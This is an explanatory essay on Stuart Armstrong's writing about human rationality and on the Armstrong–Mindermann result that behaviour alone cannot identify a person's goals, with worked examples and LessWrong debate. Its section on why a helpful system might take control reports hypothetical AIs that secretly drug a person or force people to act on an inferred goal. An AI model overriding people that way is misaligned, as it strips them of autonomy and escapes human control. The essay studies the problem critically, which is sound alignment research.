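# Stuart Armstrong's "Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational" and the problem of inferring goals from behaviour

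## How rational are humans? The goal, the comparison and the measure

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the short essay *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* in 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay addresses an old dispute over how rational people are. One camp, which Samuels and Stich (2004) associate with the "heuristics and biases" tradition in psychology in *Rationality and Psychology*, holds that human reasoning is irrational in important respects, and cites experiments on everyday judgement. Armstrong takes neither side, arguing that the question has no answer until someone specifies what humans are being compared with and how to measure the difference.

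A person's policy describes what they would do in every situation they could meet. A reward function represents their goals by scoring situations and actions. Armstrong calls this function V and includes in it the usual parts of a good life, such as wealth, security, status, happiness, friends, romance and sex. An unbounded maximiser is an imagined agent that can think without limit and always takes the best possible action for a given goal.

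### Two verdicts on the same people

Armstrong guesses that a human would score perhaps 1/10^100, or less, on a scale of V where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an unbounded maximiser of V scores 1. The score is so low because a maximiser could do many things that no person can. It could work out biology from physics and some research articles, cure several diseases and get rich on the cures. It could run a media campaign to make itself popular, or design drugs for happiness and productivity. It could even program a superintelligence to maximise V, though by definition it would do at least as well as anything it built. Armstrong thinks people overlook how far short they fall partly because they consider only a tiny fraction of the actions open to them.

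The figure of 1/10^100 is an illustration. Armstrong does not derive it, and nobody could measure it.

The case for human rationality compares humans with the random agent and uses a different measure, optimisation power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and the founder of LessWrong, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* in 2008. The measure requires ranking outcomes from worse to better, and either counting them or weighting them by how likely they would be if nobody were trying to influence the result. With counting, the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent reached is divided by the total number of outcomes. Optimisation power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of this share, so each halving of the share adds one bit. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post, someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes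 has landed in the top quarter, which is two bits.

Armstrong supposes that walking to a door takes twenty actions, and says that each time a person does it, they add at least twenty bits compared with a random agent. This assumes that every step offers at least two options and that only one sequence of choices ends at the door. With exactly two options there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so a random agent has about one chance in a million of picking the right one. With ten options at each step, the figure would rise to about 66 bits; if 1,024 of the two-option sequences reached the door, it would fall to ten. Armstrong also remarks that a real walk takes far more than twenty actions, so the twenty-bit figure, like the 1/10^100, is not an estimate.

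Still, the total grows quickly, because the probabilities of independent feats multiply and their bits therefore add. Armstrong counts thousands of bits in an ordinary day of moving about, planning, eating and talking, and suggests that people may have steered the world into the top 1/10^100 of possible outcomes, or a smaller share still. A share of 1/10^100 is about 332 bits, which seventeen walks to the door would supply. Armstrong concedes that animals optimise to a similar degree, but credits humans with longer-term planning, unusual social skills and an ability to absorb information and produce new ideas.

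Armstrong changes both the agent he compares humans with and the unit of measurement between his two arguments. A toy example can separate these two changes. In it, a million possible outcomes are ranked from best to worst, and the outcome at rank r is worth 1/r. The best outcome is worth 1 and the second-best is worth 1/2. A person reaches the hundredth, which is worth 1/100.

| | Random agent, on average | Person at rank 100 | Unbounded maximiser |
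|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.000014 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Optimisation power | 1.4 bits | 13.3 bits | 19.9 bits |

Measured in bits, the person has gone two-thirds of the way to the best possible result, but they have only 1% of its value. Their regret, which is the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward their own policy gets under the same reward function, is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The two-thirds and 1% figures are both correct, so the choice of unit alone can change whether the person looks rational, even when the comparison is always with the maximiser. The choice of comparison also matters, because when value is the measure and the random agent is the comparison, the person does nearly 700 times better than average.

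The size of an improvement in bits can differ from its size in value because bits depend only on the order of the outcomes, while value depends on how far apart they are. An earlier LessWrong post, *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), complained that the measure reflects how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is, so an AI's solution could take ten thousand more bits to find than the human one and be only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a feature of the problem, not a defect in the measure. If half of all solutions are already worth 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach that value, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

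That reply also bears on the stunningly irrational half of Armstrong's essay. If the ranking in the toy example stays the same but the top half of the outcomes are worth 0.99 or more, the person at rank 100 still has 13.3 bits, but their regret shrinks to at most 0.01. Another commenter made the point with money. Somebody who could have made a trillion dollars but made a million got a millionth of the maximum if V counts dollars, and half of it if V counts the logarithm of dollars. Both versions put every certain outcome in the same order, though they would rank gambles differently. Armstrong's very low score for humans therefore requires a V that keeps rising steeply far beyond anything people now achieve. Someone who thinks a healthy life among friends already secures most of what is worth having will not arrive at a score close to 1/10^100.

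Armstrong concludes that how rational people are depends on what one compares them with (a random policy, say, or unbounded rationality) and on the measure (optimisation power or expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of the results). No simple intrinsic measure exists, so anyone for whom the question matters has to specify both the comparison and the measure. He keeps the human goal roughly fixed throughout the essay and says it makes little difference which of the adequate versions of V one picks. He does not claim that the answer depends on which goals one attributes to a person.

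One commenter extended the conclusion to AI, arguing that any realistic system will have limited computing resources and its own heuristics, and therefore its own biases. The commenter thought this was a problem for attempts to predict what a superintelligence would do by assuming that it will be rational.

Economists and decision theorists often use a different measure from Armstrong's two. They ask whether choices are consistent, for instance whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. According to the psychologist Keith Stanovich in *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals*, other animals are largely rational by this test, and humans can do worse than they do. Stanovich sees no paradox in this, because simpler minds can follow the rules more easily. Humans respond to context and symbols and judge their own desires, all of which make inconsistency more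 likely. A consistency test also doesn't measure whether choices benefit the chooser, so someone who consistently pursued their own ruin would pass.

### Where the goal comes in

Value and optimisation power can only be calculated relative to a goal. The person at the door exerted twenty bits of optimisation power if they wanted to be there. If the door was where they least wanted to be, the same twenty steps count as zero bits, because every other outcome was at least as good.

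In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses a coin to illustrate the problem of identifying a goal. Thirty flips produce one of about a billion equally likely strings. If a mind had wanted exactly that string, it would have achieved thirty bits of optimisation, so we need a way to judge whether there was such a mind. Yudkowsky proposes using part of the evidence to infer what the supposed mind wants and another part to estimate how powerful it is, then checking whether the two together predict the rest. The hypothesis has to shorten the description of the evidence by more than its own length. For the coin it saves nothing, because naming the desired string takes as long as reporting the flips.

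Without a constraint like that, any behaviour can look perfect. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a reader proposed scoring an agent against every possible goal and keeping the goal with the highest score. The reader recognised that this method would give everyone the goal of making sure that the laws of physics hold, and that everyone would achieve it completely.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a simpler version of the trick. Its reward function gives 1 when a person does what they actually do and 0 for anything else. The person therefore gets the maximum reward at every step and has zero regret. Under this reward function, someone who drops their keys down a drain has made no mistake, because the goal assigned to them includes dropping the keys.

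This matters most for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer an unknown reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not single out one reward function. The 2020 essay mentions neither this theorem nor IRL, and doesn't need to, because Armstrong specifies the goal beforehand from common knowledge of what people like. Both of the essay's verdicts depend on that choice of goal, since "adequate" has to exclude the drain and observed behaviour alone is not enough to exclude it.

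### Rational within limits

Readers who objected to Armstrong's essay mostly criticised the comparison with a maximiser. One argued that pursuing V in the extreme way described would take enormous effort with no assurance of success, that V should also include avoiding pain, and that people can be rational only within their limited intelligence. Including pain and effort in V changes the goal, but an unbounded maximiser of V would take them into account and find a less painful way to do better than we do. The objection about limited intelligence is more serious. Someone in the thread replied that "within the limits of their intelligence" could "excuse any error, bias, and failure". The objector answered that nobody calls a person irrational for failing to fly away from a lion, but that they could for going into the forest without a gun, because the person was able to take one.

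The exchange partly confuses two uses of a standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* separates normative theories, which supply the standard for evaluating a decision, from prescriptive ones, which recommend what a particular kind of agent ought to do given its abilities. It gives the example of arithmetic, where the same axioms define correct addition for a child and an adult, though a sensible teacher would give them different lessons. An unbounded maximiser can likewise be a standard for evaluating people's decisions even if nobody advises them to become one. The lion example shows that this would be terrible advice, but the distance Armstrong describes could still be real.

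Humans can also be compared with an agent that falls between the random one and the unbounded one. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man", who has complete information, perfect foresight and the ability to solve any optimisation problem, with a model of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. He called this bounded rationality. The statistician Leonard Savage described a problem with the older ideal in a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To follow the theory strictly, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox.

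Resource rationality is one such attempt. Tom Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk for the website Edge, describes it as a choice among algorithms, meaning ways of reaching a decision. Given the computations an agent can perform and the time or other resources each one takes, a rational agent uses the algorithm that best balances the expected utility of the resulting action against the resources used to choose it. This gives "within the limits" a definite meaning, provided that someone has specified the available computations and the resources each one takes.

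Griffiths applies this to a well-known bias, overestimating the chance of rare disasters such as shark attacks and plane crashes. Evaluating an action properly would mean going through every possible outcome, which takes too long, so suppose you imagine a handful instead. If you draw them according to their true probabilities, you will usually miss the rare catastrophe. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, Griffiths says you would have to imagine something like 51 rounds to be 99.9% sure of declining to play. (If one imagined death is enough to put you off, 38 rounds will do for 99.9%, and 51 is the number for 99.99%.) It works better to draw outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their utility, good or bad. Take a swim with a one in a thousand chance of a shark attack worth −1,000, and otherwise a pleasant hour worth 1. The two products are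 almost equal, so about half the outcomes the swimmer imagines should be shark attacks. By the classical standard this is far too much worry, but Griffiths argues that it is the best strategy available to someone with only a few moments to decide.

The choice of comparison also affects what an observer concludes about people's goals. Armstrong's maximiser would cure several diseases. People have not cured cancer, so an observer who assumed they were unbounded maximisers would have to infer that they did not much want to. Griffiths uses the same case to argue that a machine trying to learn what humans want needs a model of their cognitive limits, so that it does not conclude they don't care about something they are unable to do.

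Resource limits do not explain all human error. The political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar and fat even after being told that it harms them, which is hardly due to a lack of calculation, and Griffiths agreed that resource limits do not explain every case. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They grant that many biases could in theory be recast as optimal uses of limited computation in some ancestral environment, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. Axelrod's example illustrates the difference, since an appetite that once helped people survive now works against what they say they want. The objection has less force against Griffiths's swimmer, whose utilities are the swimmer's own and do not depend on an ancestral environment. The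 practical difficulty remains in both cases. Someone has to establish which computations a person can perform and how much effort each one takes, without inferring either from the behaviour being judged. Otherwise the analyst can make any blunder optimal by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort, as the reply in the LessWrong thread complained.

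## Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Armstrong's essay could rely on common knowledge for the human goal, but an observer who had only a person's behaviour would have to infer both the goal and how good the person is at pursuing it. Someone who never learns the piano may not have wanted to, or may have wanted to and kept putting it off. In a 2018 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this problem and show that it has no unique solution.

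### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person moves through a set of states, choosing an action in each one according to a policy π. Each action leads to a new state with some fixed probability. A reward function R gives scores from −1 to 1, and a planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner represents everything about how the person turns goals into actions, including their foresight, forgetfulness and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce the policy that the person actually follows.

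Armstrong and Mindermann assume an ideal observer who knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. This observer can already predict every action, so watching more behaviour would teach them nothing. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a similar challenge, the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find a reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is easy only compared with the one facing a real observer, who has far less information and computing power, and Christiano thought it was far from solved.

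The paper's Theorem 1 has two parts. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. For any planner that can produce π, there is also a reward function that the planner turns into π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. The second half is true by definition, because a planner that can produce π must produce it from some reward function. So behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could not have produced it.

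Excluding planners that ignore their goal, on the grounds that they are not really planners, would not help. Consider a planner that is perfectly rational for every reward function except R, and returns π when given R. This planner does respond to goals, and it is still compatible with the person.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the observer has to average over planners, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this average is undefined until someone specifies how likely each planner is. Treating all planners as equally likely, which might look neutral, leaves the observer's beliefs about the reward function unchanged. For example, a world with three states and two actions has eight possible policies, and for any given reward function, exactly one-eighth of all planners return the policy the observer saw,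 so every reward function explains the behaviour equally well.

### One student, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs mechanically from the policy. They call such pairs degenerate because none of them is a believable account of what the person wants.

The indifferent pair combines the planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Under this pair, the person wants nothing but still behaves as they do.

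The greedy pair consists of a planner and a reward function. The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so dropping one's keys down a drain does not count as a mistake.

In the anti-greedy pair, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The pair therefore describes someone who consistently chooses what they hate.

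The anti-greedy pair is one case of a construction that works for any pair of planner and reward function. The negative of a planner p, written −p, treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the original policy, because the two minus signs cancel. This means that every explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart that predicts exactly the same actions but attributes the opposite goals to the person.

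Suppose we observe a student on three evenings. The student studies when rested, watches TV when tired, and watches TV the night before an exam. Assume that one evening's choice doesn't affect the next, and that each evening the better option is worth 1 and the other 0. A plausible reading is that studying is better except when the student is tired, and that the student's planner chooses wrongly under exam pressure. The table gives the student's regret for each evening.

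| Pair | Rested, studies | Tired, watches TV | Exam next day, watches TV | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negation of the believable pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anti-greedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

(In the indifferent pair both options are worth 0. In the negated pairs the scores are 0 and −1, but adding 1 to all of them would leave the regret unchanged.)

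In Armstrong's essay, how rational humans seem depends on what they are compared with and how rationality is measured. In the student example, both are fixed, because regret always compares the student with the best possible policy. The student can still be judged anywhere from flawless to wrong every time, depending on the goal attributed to them.

A footnote in the paper mistakenly gives the regret of the anti-greedy pair as −1 at each step. By Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition, it is 0 − (−1), or +1. Regret can never be negative, because no policy does better than the best one. None of the proofs depends on the sign.

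Armstrong's LessWrong post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the same result, and one reader tried to rule out these pairs with an example. At breakfast, the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and could have made a sandwich or stabbed themselves, and made the sandwich. The anti-greedy pair implies that they wanted to stab themselves. We can reject that pair, but only because we already know that people seldom want this, and we did not learn it from the reader's choice. Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject any particular reward function, but that a great many others remain.

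### Ambiguities that more evidence removes

Researchers in IRL knew long before 2018 that behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the causes into two types. One type, representational unidentifiability, comes from the way we write rewards down. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant changes no decision, so an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves just like one with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include in this type the constant reward function, which makes every policy optimal and which no experiment can exclude.

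Experimental unidentifiability arises because behaviour in a single environment may not provide enough information to identify a goal. A student who walks through a park to the library every day may like the library or the park. An observer could test this by closing the library and seeing whether the walks continue. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely change how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

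In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a large family of reward functions that can be told apart only by changing the environment. For example, a commuter's reward function could be altered to add 5 for boarding a train and subtract 5 during the ride. As long as boarding always leads to the ride, the two amounts cancel (ignoring any discounting of later rewards) and the commuter behaves as before. But if the train doors jammed, a commuter with the altered reward function would get 5 for each failed attempt to board and never give up, while one with the original would go home. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to identify its rewards up to a constant.

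All of these results assume that the agent is rational, or rational apart from random variation of a known form. Without that assumption, closing the library no longer settles what the student wants. A student who keeps walking through the park may love the park, or may be following a habit that no longer serves a purpose. If the walks stop, perhaps the student only wanted to reach the library, or perhaps the closure was so upsetting that the student gave up something enjoyable. Further experiments add more behaviour, but it can be explained by changing the assumed planner rather than the assumed goal. Since a full policy already covers every situation the person could meet, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing more environments need not remove this third kind of ambiguity. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) accepts this, starting from the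 premise that a method must either assume how people turn goals into behaviour or learn it from cases in which the goals are already known.

### The price of a wrong guess

An AI that doesn't know the exact goal can't fall back on a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that receive false reward signals. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out under the shower and gives the highest possible reading. The robot could distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but the reading for baking cakes might be the false one. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any reward function and any kind of corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least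 half that of the worst policy available.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent act for t steps. If the true reward function is R, there is another possible world in which it is 1 − R and the corruption gives the agent identical readings. The agent cannot tell these worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total of G under R, it earns t − G under 1 − R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R. The agent's regret is then M − G under R and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under 1 − R. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

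Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a version of the optimal policy for a person's reward function that unknown biases have corrupted. In the student's case, an assistant might have to decide how all three evenings go without knowing whether the believable goal or its opposite is correct. Whatever it picks, its regrets under the two goals sum to 3, so any fixed plan has a regret of at least 2 under one of them. Tossing a coin each evening lowers the expected regret to 1.5 under both goals, which is half the maximum, and no method can guarantee less.

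This result describes a worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, because allowing every form of corruption removes all connection between the signal and the truth. The worst-case result still rules out one apparently safe option, letting the student do whatever they would have done anyway, because that is the worst possible plan under the anti-greedy reward function. Imitation also can't improve on the person. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour yields only a perfect mimic, and that any improvement has to come from a model of which actions were mistakes, which he calls "the main affair".

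Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot get from what is to what ought to be without extra assumptions. The comparison is a little loose, because what a student wants is arguably just a fact about the student. But the observer needs the reward function to say that watching TV on exam night was a mistake, and to decide what an assistant should aim for. Both are judgements about what should happen, which a record of behaviour doesn't contain.

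### Changed goals and overridden goals

The same gap appears when an intervention changes how a person acts. Armstrong illustrates it with an agent so simple that we can know its entire program. The agent presses button 0 every turn. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to button 1, and another press of X switches it back. After many turns, the agent shuts off.

Suppose the agent runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth. If the agent's goal is to press button 0, it scores 4 out of 10, and X resembles coercive brain surgery. If its goal is to press button 1, it scores 6, and X resembles release from a tiresome social obligation. If X changes which button the agent enjoys, it scores 10. One reader asked why these goals should count as more natural than, say, maximising the total number of presses, which would also score 10. Nothing in the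 program shows which of these goals the agent has.

Another reader objected that the puzzle leaves out biology. In this reader's view, pressing X damages the agent if it lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, and otherwise only changes its goal. This answers the puzzle only by assuming that whatever reduces fitness is damage, which would mean that contraception damages the people who choose it.

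The choice between these readings matters when an AI acts on its conclusions. Armstrong's earlier post *Rationality and overriding human preferences* describes a hypothetical AI that can secretly inject a person with heroin. After an injection, the person chooses more heroin; without one, they choose a feast. Suppose the feast scores 1/2 for genuine enjoyment and heroin scores 0, while heroin scores 1 for raw pleasure. Two explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly. One is that they always want enjoyment, but the injection takes away their control. The other is that they are perfectly rational and have a twisted goal, which is enjoyment if nobody injects them and pleasure if somebody does. An AI that attributes the twisted goal to them will inject them, because this raises the score from 1/2 to 1, whereas an AI that attributes the constant goal will leave them alone, because an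 injection would lower the score from 1/2 to 0.

The post uses regret to measure how far an AI has overridden someone. The injected person has a regret of 1/2 if their goal is enjoyment, since they could have had the feast, but no regret if their goal is the twisted one. In that second case, the AI hasn't overridden them at all by this measure.

### Why a helpful system might take control

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI might override a person's behaviour even if it considered the twisted goal very improbable. Their AI chooses once between leaving a person as they are and replacing their behaviour with the policy that is best for a new reward function it picks. The AI is nearly certain that the person's real goal stays the same throughout, but it gives a small probability, ε, to a twisted goal that becomes the new reward function after the override.

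A perfectly rational person, left alone, achieves the highest value their real goal allows, say 0.8. An override is worth ε times the best score under the new goal, plus (1 − ε) times the new behaviour's value under the real goal. Suppose ε is 1% and the AI picks a goal so easy that the person can score 1 on it. If the new behaviour is still worth 0.799 under the real goal, the override is worth 0.01 + 0.791, or about 0.801, so the AI prefers it to leaving the person alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, where a large enough prize outweighs a tiny probability. They think it very plausible that a suitable goal exists, but don't prove it. In this example, the AI would leave the person alone if the override reduced the value under the real goal by much more than 0.002.

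If the person is irrational, the AI doesn't need the twisted goal. It can force the person to pursue their real goal rationally. Left alone, the student scores 2 out of 3 on the believable reward function. An AI that made the student open the books on exam night would raise the score to 3. Other researchers had argued in 2017 that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational human. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI would take control away from such a human, and they describe this as the darker side of that argument.

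Armstrong and Mindermann extend the real reward function to the overridden person by ignoring the override, so the function leaves out any dislike of being forced. If it included the student's dislike of compulsion, and that dislike were worth more than 1, the AI would gain nothing by stepping in. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Their definition of overriding also ignores whether the person minds being forced. An action counts as an override if it leads to a situation in which the person's behaviour has high regret, so forcing the student to study is not an override, while leaving the student in front of the TV is a mild one. They accept this because they see no natural default against which to measure interference.

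The argument also assumes that the AI has found the right goal. If it had settled on the negation of the believable pair, which fits the student's behaviour just as well, the same reasoning would lead it to make the student watch TV when rested, study when tired, and watch TV again before the exam. The student's score under the believable reward function would then fall from 2 to 0.

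## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

Behaviour is compatible with every reward function, but scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the same data. Suppose a sequence of binary digits begins 0101010101. If every continuation is equally likely, no method of predicting the next digit beats any other on average. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems. People usually respond to them by applying Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. "Keep alternating" is simpler than "alternate ten times and then stop", so we expect a 0.

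Preferring the simplest explanation has a good record. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) offers a justification for regularisation, the machine-learning practice of accepting a slightly worse fit to the data to get a simpler model. The University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* describes research suggesting that a built-in bias towards simplicity helps explain why neural networks learn so well. Armstrong at first thought that simplicity might also identify the right planner and reward function, but he and Mindermann argue that it does not.

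### Measuring simplicity

Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million alternating digits have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. An observer can use this measure to set prior probabilities, halving the probability for each extra bit, so an explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.

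The length of a program depends on the programming language. An object's complexity in one language exceeds its complexity in another by at most the length of a translator between them, but that translator can be arbitrarily long. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the believable pair and every other pair needs a very long description, and Occam's razor would then succeed trivially. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, have short programs. They leave it to intuition how short is short enough, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

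### Two results about simple pairs

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, and each basic operation takes 100 bits. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so adding that one operation to a program for the pair gives a program for the policy. The pair's program must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, because a shorter one would give the policy a program of less than a million bits.

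The degenerate pairs lie just above this floor. Building the indifferent pair from the policy takes two operations, one for the planner and one for the reward function, for a total of 1,000,200 bits. The greedy pair also takes two operations, and the anti-greedy pair takes three. All of them are within 400 bits of the simplest compatible pair, whichever pair that is. Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 generalises this result. In a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within a fixed constant of the lowest complexity of any compatible pair. According to *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, the simplest explanations of human behaviour include the claims that we are always fully rational, that we are always fully anti-rational, and that we have no preferences.

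Proposition 8 considers putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. This is a single basic operation, and doing it twice restores the original pair, so the complexities of the original and negated pairs differ by at most the length of that operation, which is 100 bits here. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the believable account of the student over the one in which the student would rather watch TV when rested and study when tired.

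If each bit halves the probability, a gap of 400 bits is a factor of 2^400, even though 400 is a tiny share of a million. A reviewer of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS made a related complaint. Their theorem in that version placed the degenerate pairs among a certain number of the simplest pairs, but this number grew exponentially with a constant they gave no upper bound for. The published propositions limit how much simpler the believable pair can be than the degenerate ones, but do not show that it is more complex.

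### The unproved step

In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the complexity of the believable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum. They admit that their arguments are mostly qualitative, since anyone who could define such a pair formally would probably have solved the problem already.

One argument is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A believable pair would have to specify how much anchoring distorts each person's bids, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would have to do the same for every other bias in every situation. Spotting other people's mistakes is easy for us, but so are social skills, which are very hard to program.

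Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within a single culture disagree about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's answers violate standard decision theory. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A particular believable pair would therefore contain information about the judge's culture, personality and history as well as the policy of the person being judged.

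Their remaining argument, which they call indicative but not a proof, is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer goals and biases from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

The submitted version of the paper instead derived the result from the assumption that a person's biases are complex even to someone who already has the policy. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification, but later found the reply convincing.

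### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong that the believable pair might be the simplest way to generate the policy. The shortest program for the policy would then compute the believable planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. The million bits in the example would already contain the believable pair. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would contain the believable pair too, plus a few extra operations. A search from the shortest program upwards would therefore reach the believable pair first. Kokotajlo called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, and it is consistent with both propositions.

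Kokotajlo argued that the case for Conjecture 9 does not rule out this hypothesis. The believable pair can be extremely complex and still be the simplest way to generate an extremely complex policy. The pair does contain information that the policy does not, but so does every other way of generating the policy, including the simplest.

He also thought the argument proved too much, because it applies to physics as well. Physicists explain the history of the world by pairing initial conditions with laws. One degenerate pair combines an empty void with a single law, that exactly this history happens. Another takes the entire history as its initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly more complex than the history itself. The real laws are complicated, they contain information that the history doesn't (such as what would have happened if someone had acted differently),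 and physicists haven't found them all. If the argument defeats Occam's razor for human goals, it should also defeat it for physics.

One commenter was willing to accept that conclusion about physics, at least for an observer who judged theories only by Kolmogorov complexity and fit. The commenter thought the case against finding goals this way was even stronger, because many pairs are about as complex as the right one, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the right one were the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity is not equal complexity. Adding a needless complication to a good theory makes it longer, so a search for the shortest theory would not select the altered version.

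### Zipped files and minus signs

Armstrong disputed the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding a person's policy, and he agreed that simplicity can help with that. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. In his post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this is harmless because we could use either one. Data also can't distinguish between two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, but that choice matters because an assistant that serves one set may work against the other. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also care about what would have happened under different conditions, so they too need the right split, in their case between laws and initial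 conditions.

Armstrong then offered a more precise argument for Conjecture 9, based on what he called the bias function, which gives a person's regret in every situation. For the degenerate pairs, this function gives the same number everywhere. For the believable account of the student, it gives 0, 0 and 1 on the three evenings, and for a whole human life it would be a huge, irregular table. A program for the believable pair can compute both the policy and this table, so it must be about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong compared this to two zipped files. One unzips to a picture and perhaps a small blank image, and the other unzips to the same picture and a large, detailed second image. If the second image is at least partly independent of the picture, the file that contains it must be larger.

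Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, the compressed policy already contains the believable planner and reward function, so the bias function is not independent of it and adds almost nothing. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but he said this claim needed support, and the fact that nobody had found one was evidence against it.

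The failure of philosophers and economists to find the believable pair is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's hypothesis. An object has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program can generate it, whether or not anyone could find that program, and no general method can calculate the complexity of an arbitrary object. Even if the hypothesis were true, extracting the pair could require searching for the shortest program that generates an entire human policy, so we would expect philosophers and economists to have failed anyway.

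A better reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the shortest program for a human policy might simulate evolution or the growth of a brain without ever computing a planner or a reward function. Someone would then need extra information to extract the believable pair. Similarly, a chess program that learned by playing against itself may have a billion parameters, but 50,000 bytes of code might be enough to recreate it by rerunning its training. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long that would take. Kokotajlo expects that the simplest account of human behaviour will have many components, and that people will have to debate which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. Partly for this reason, he suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, though he complained that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown it.

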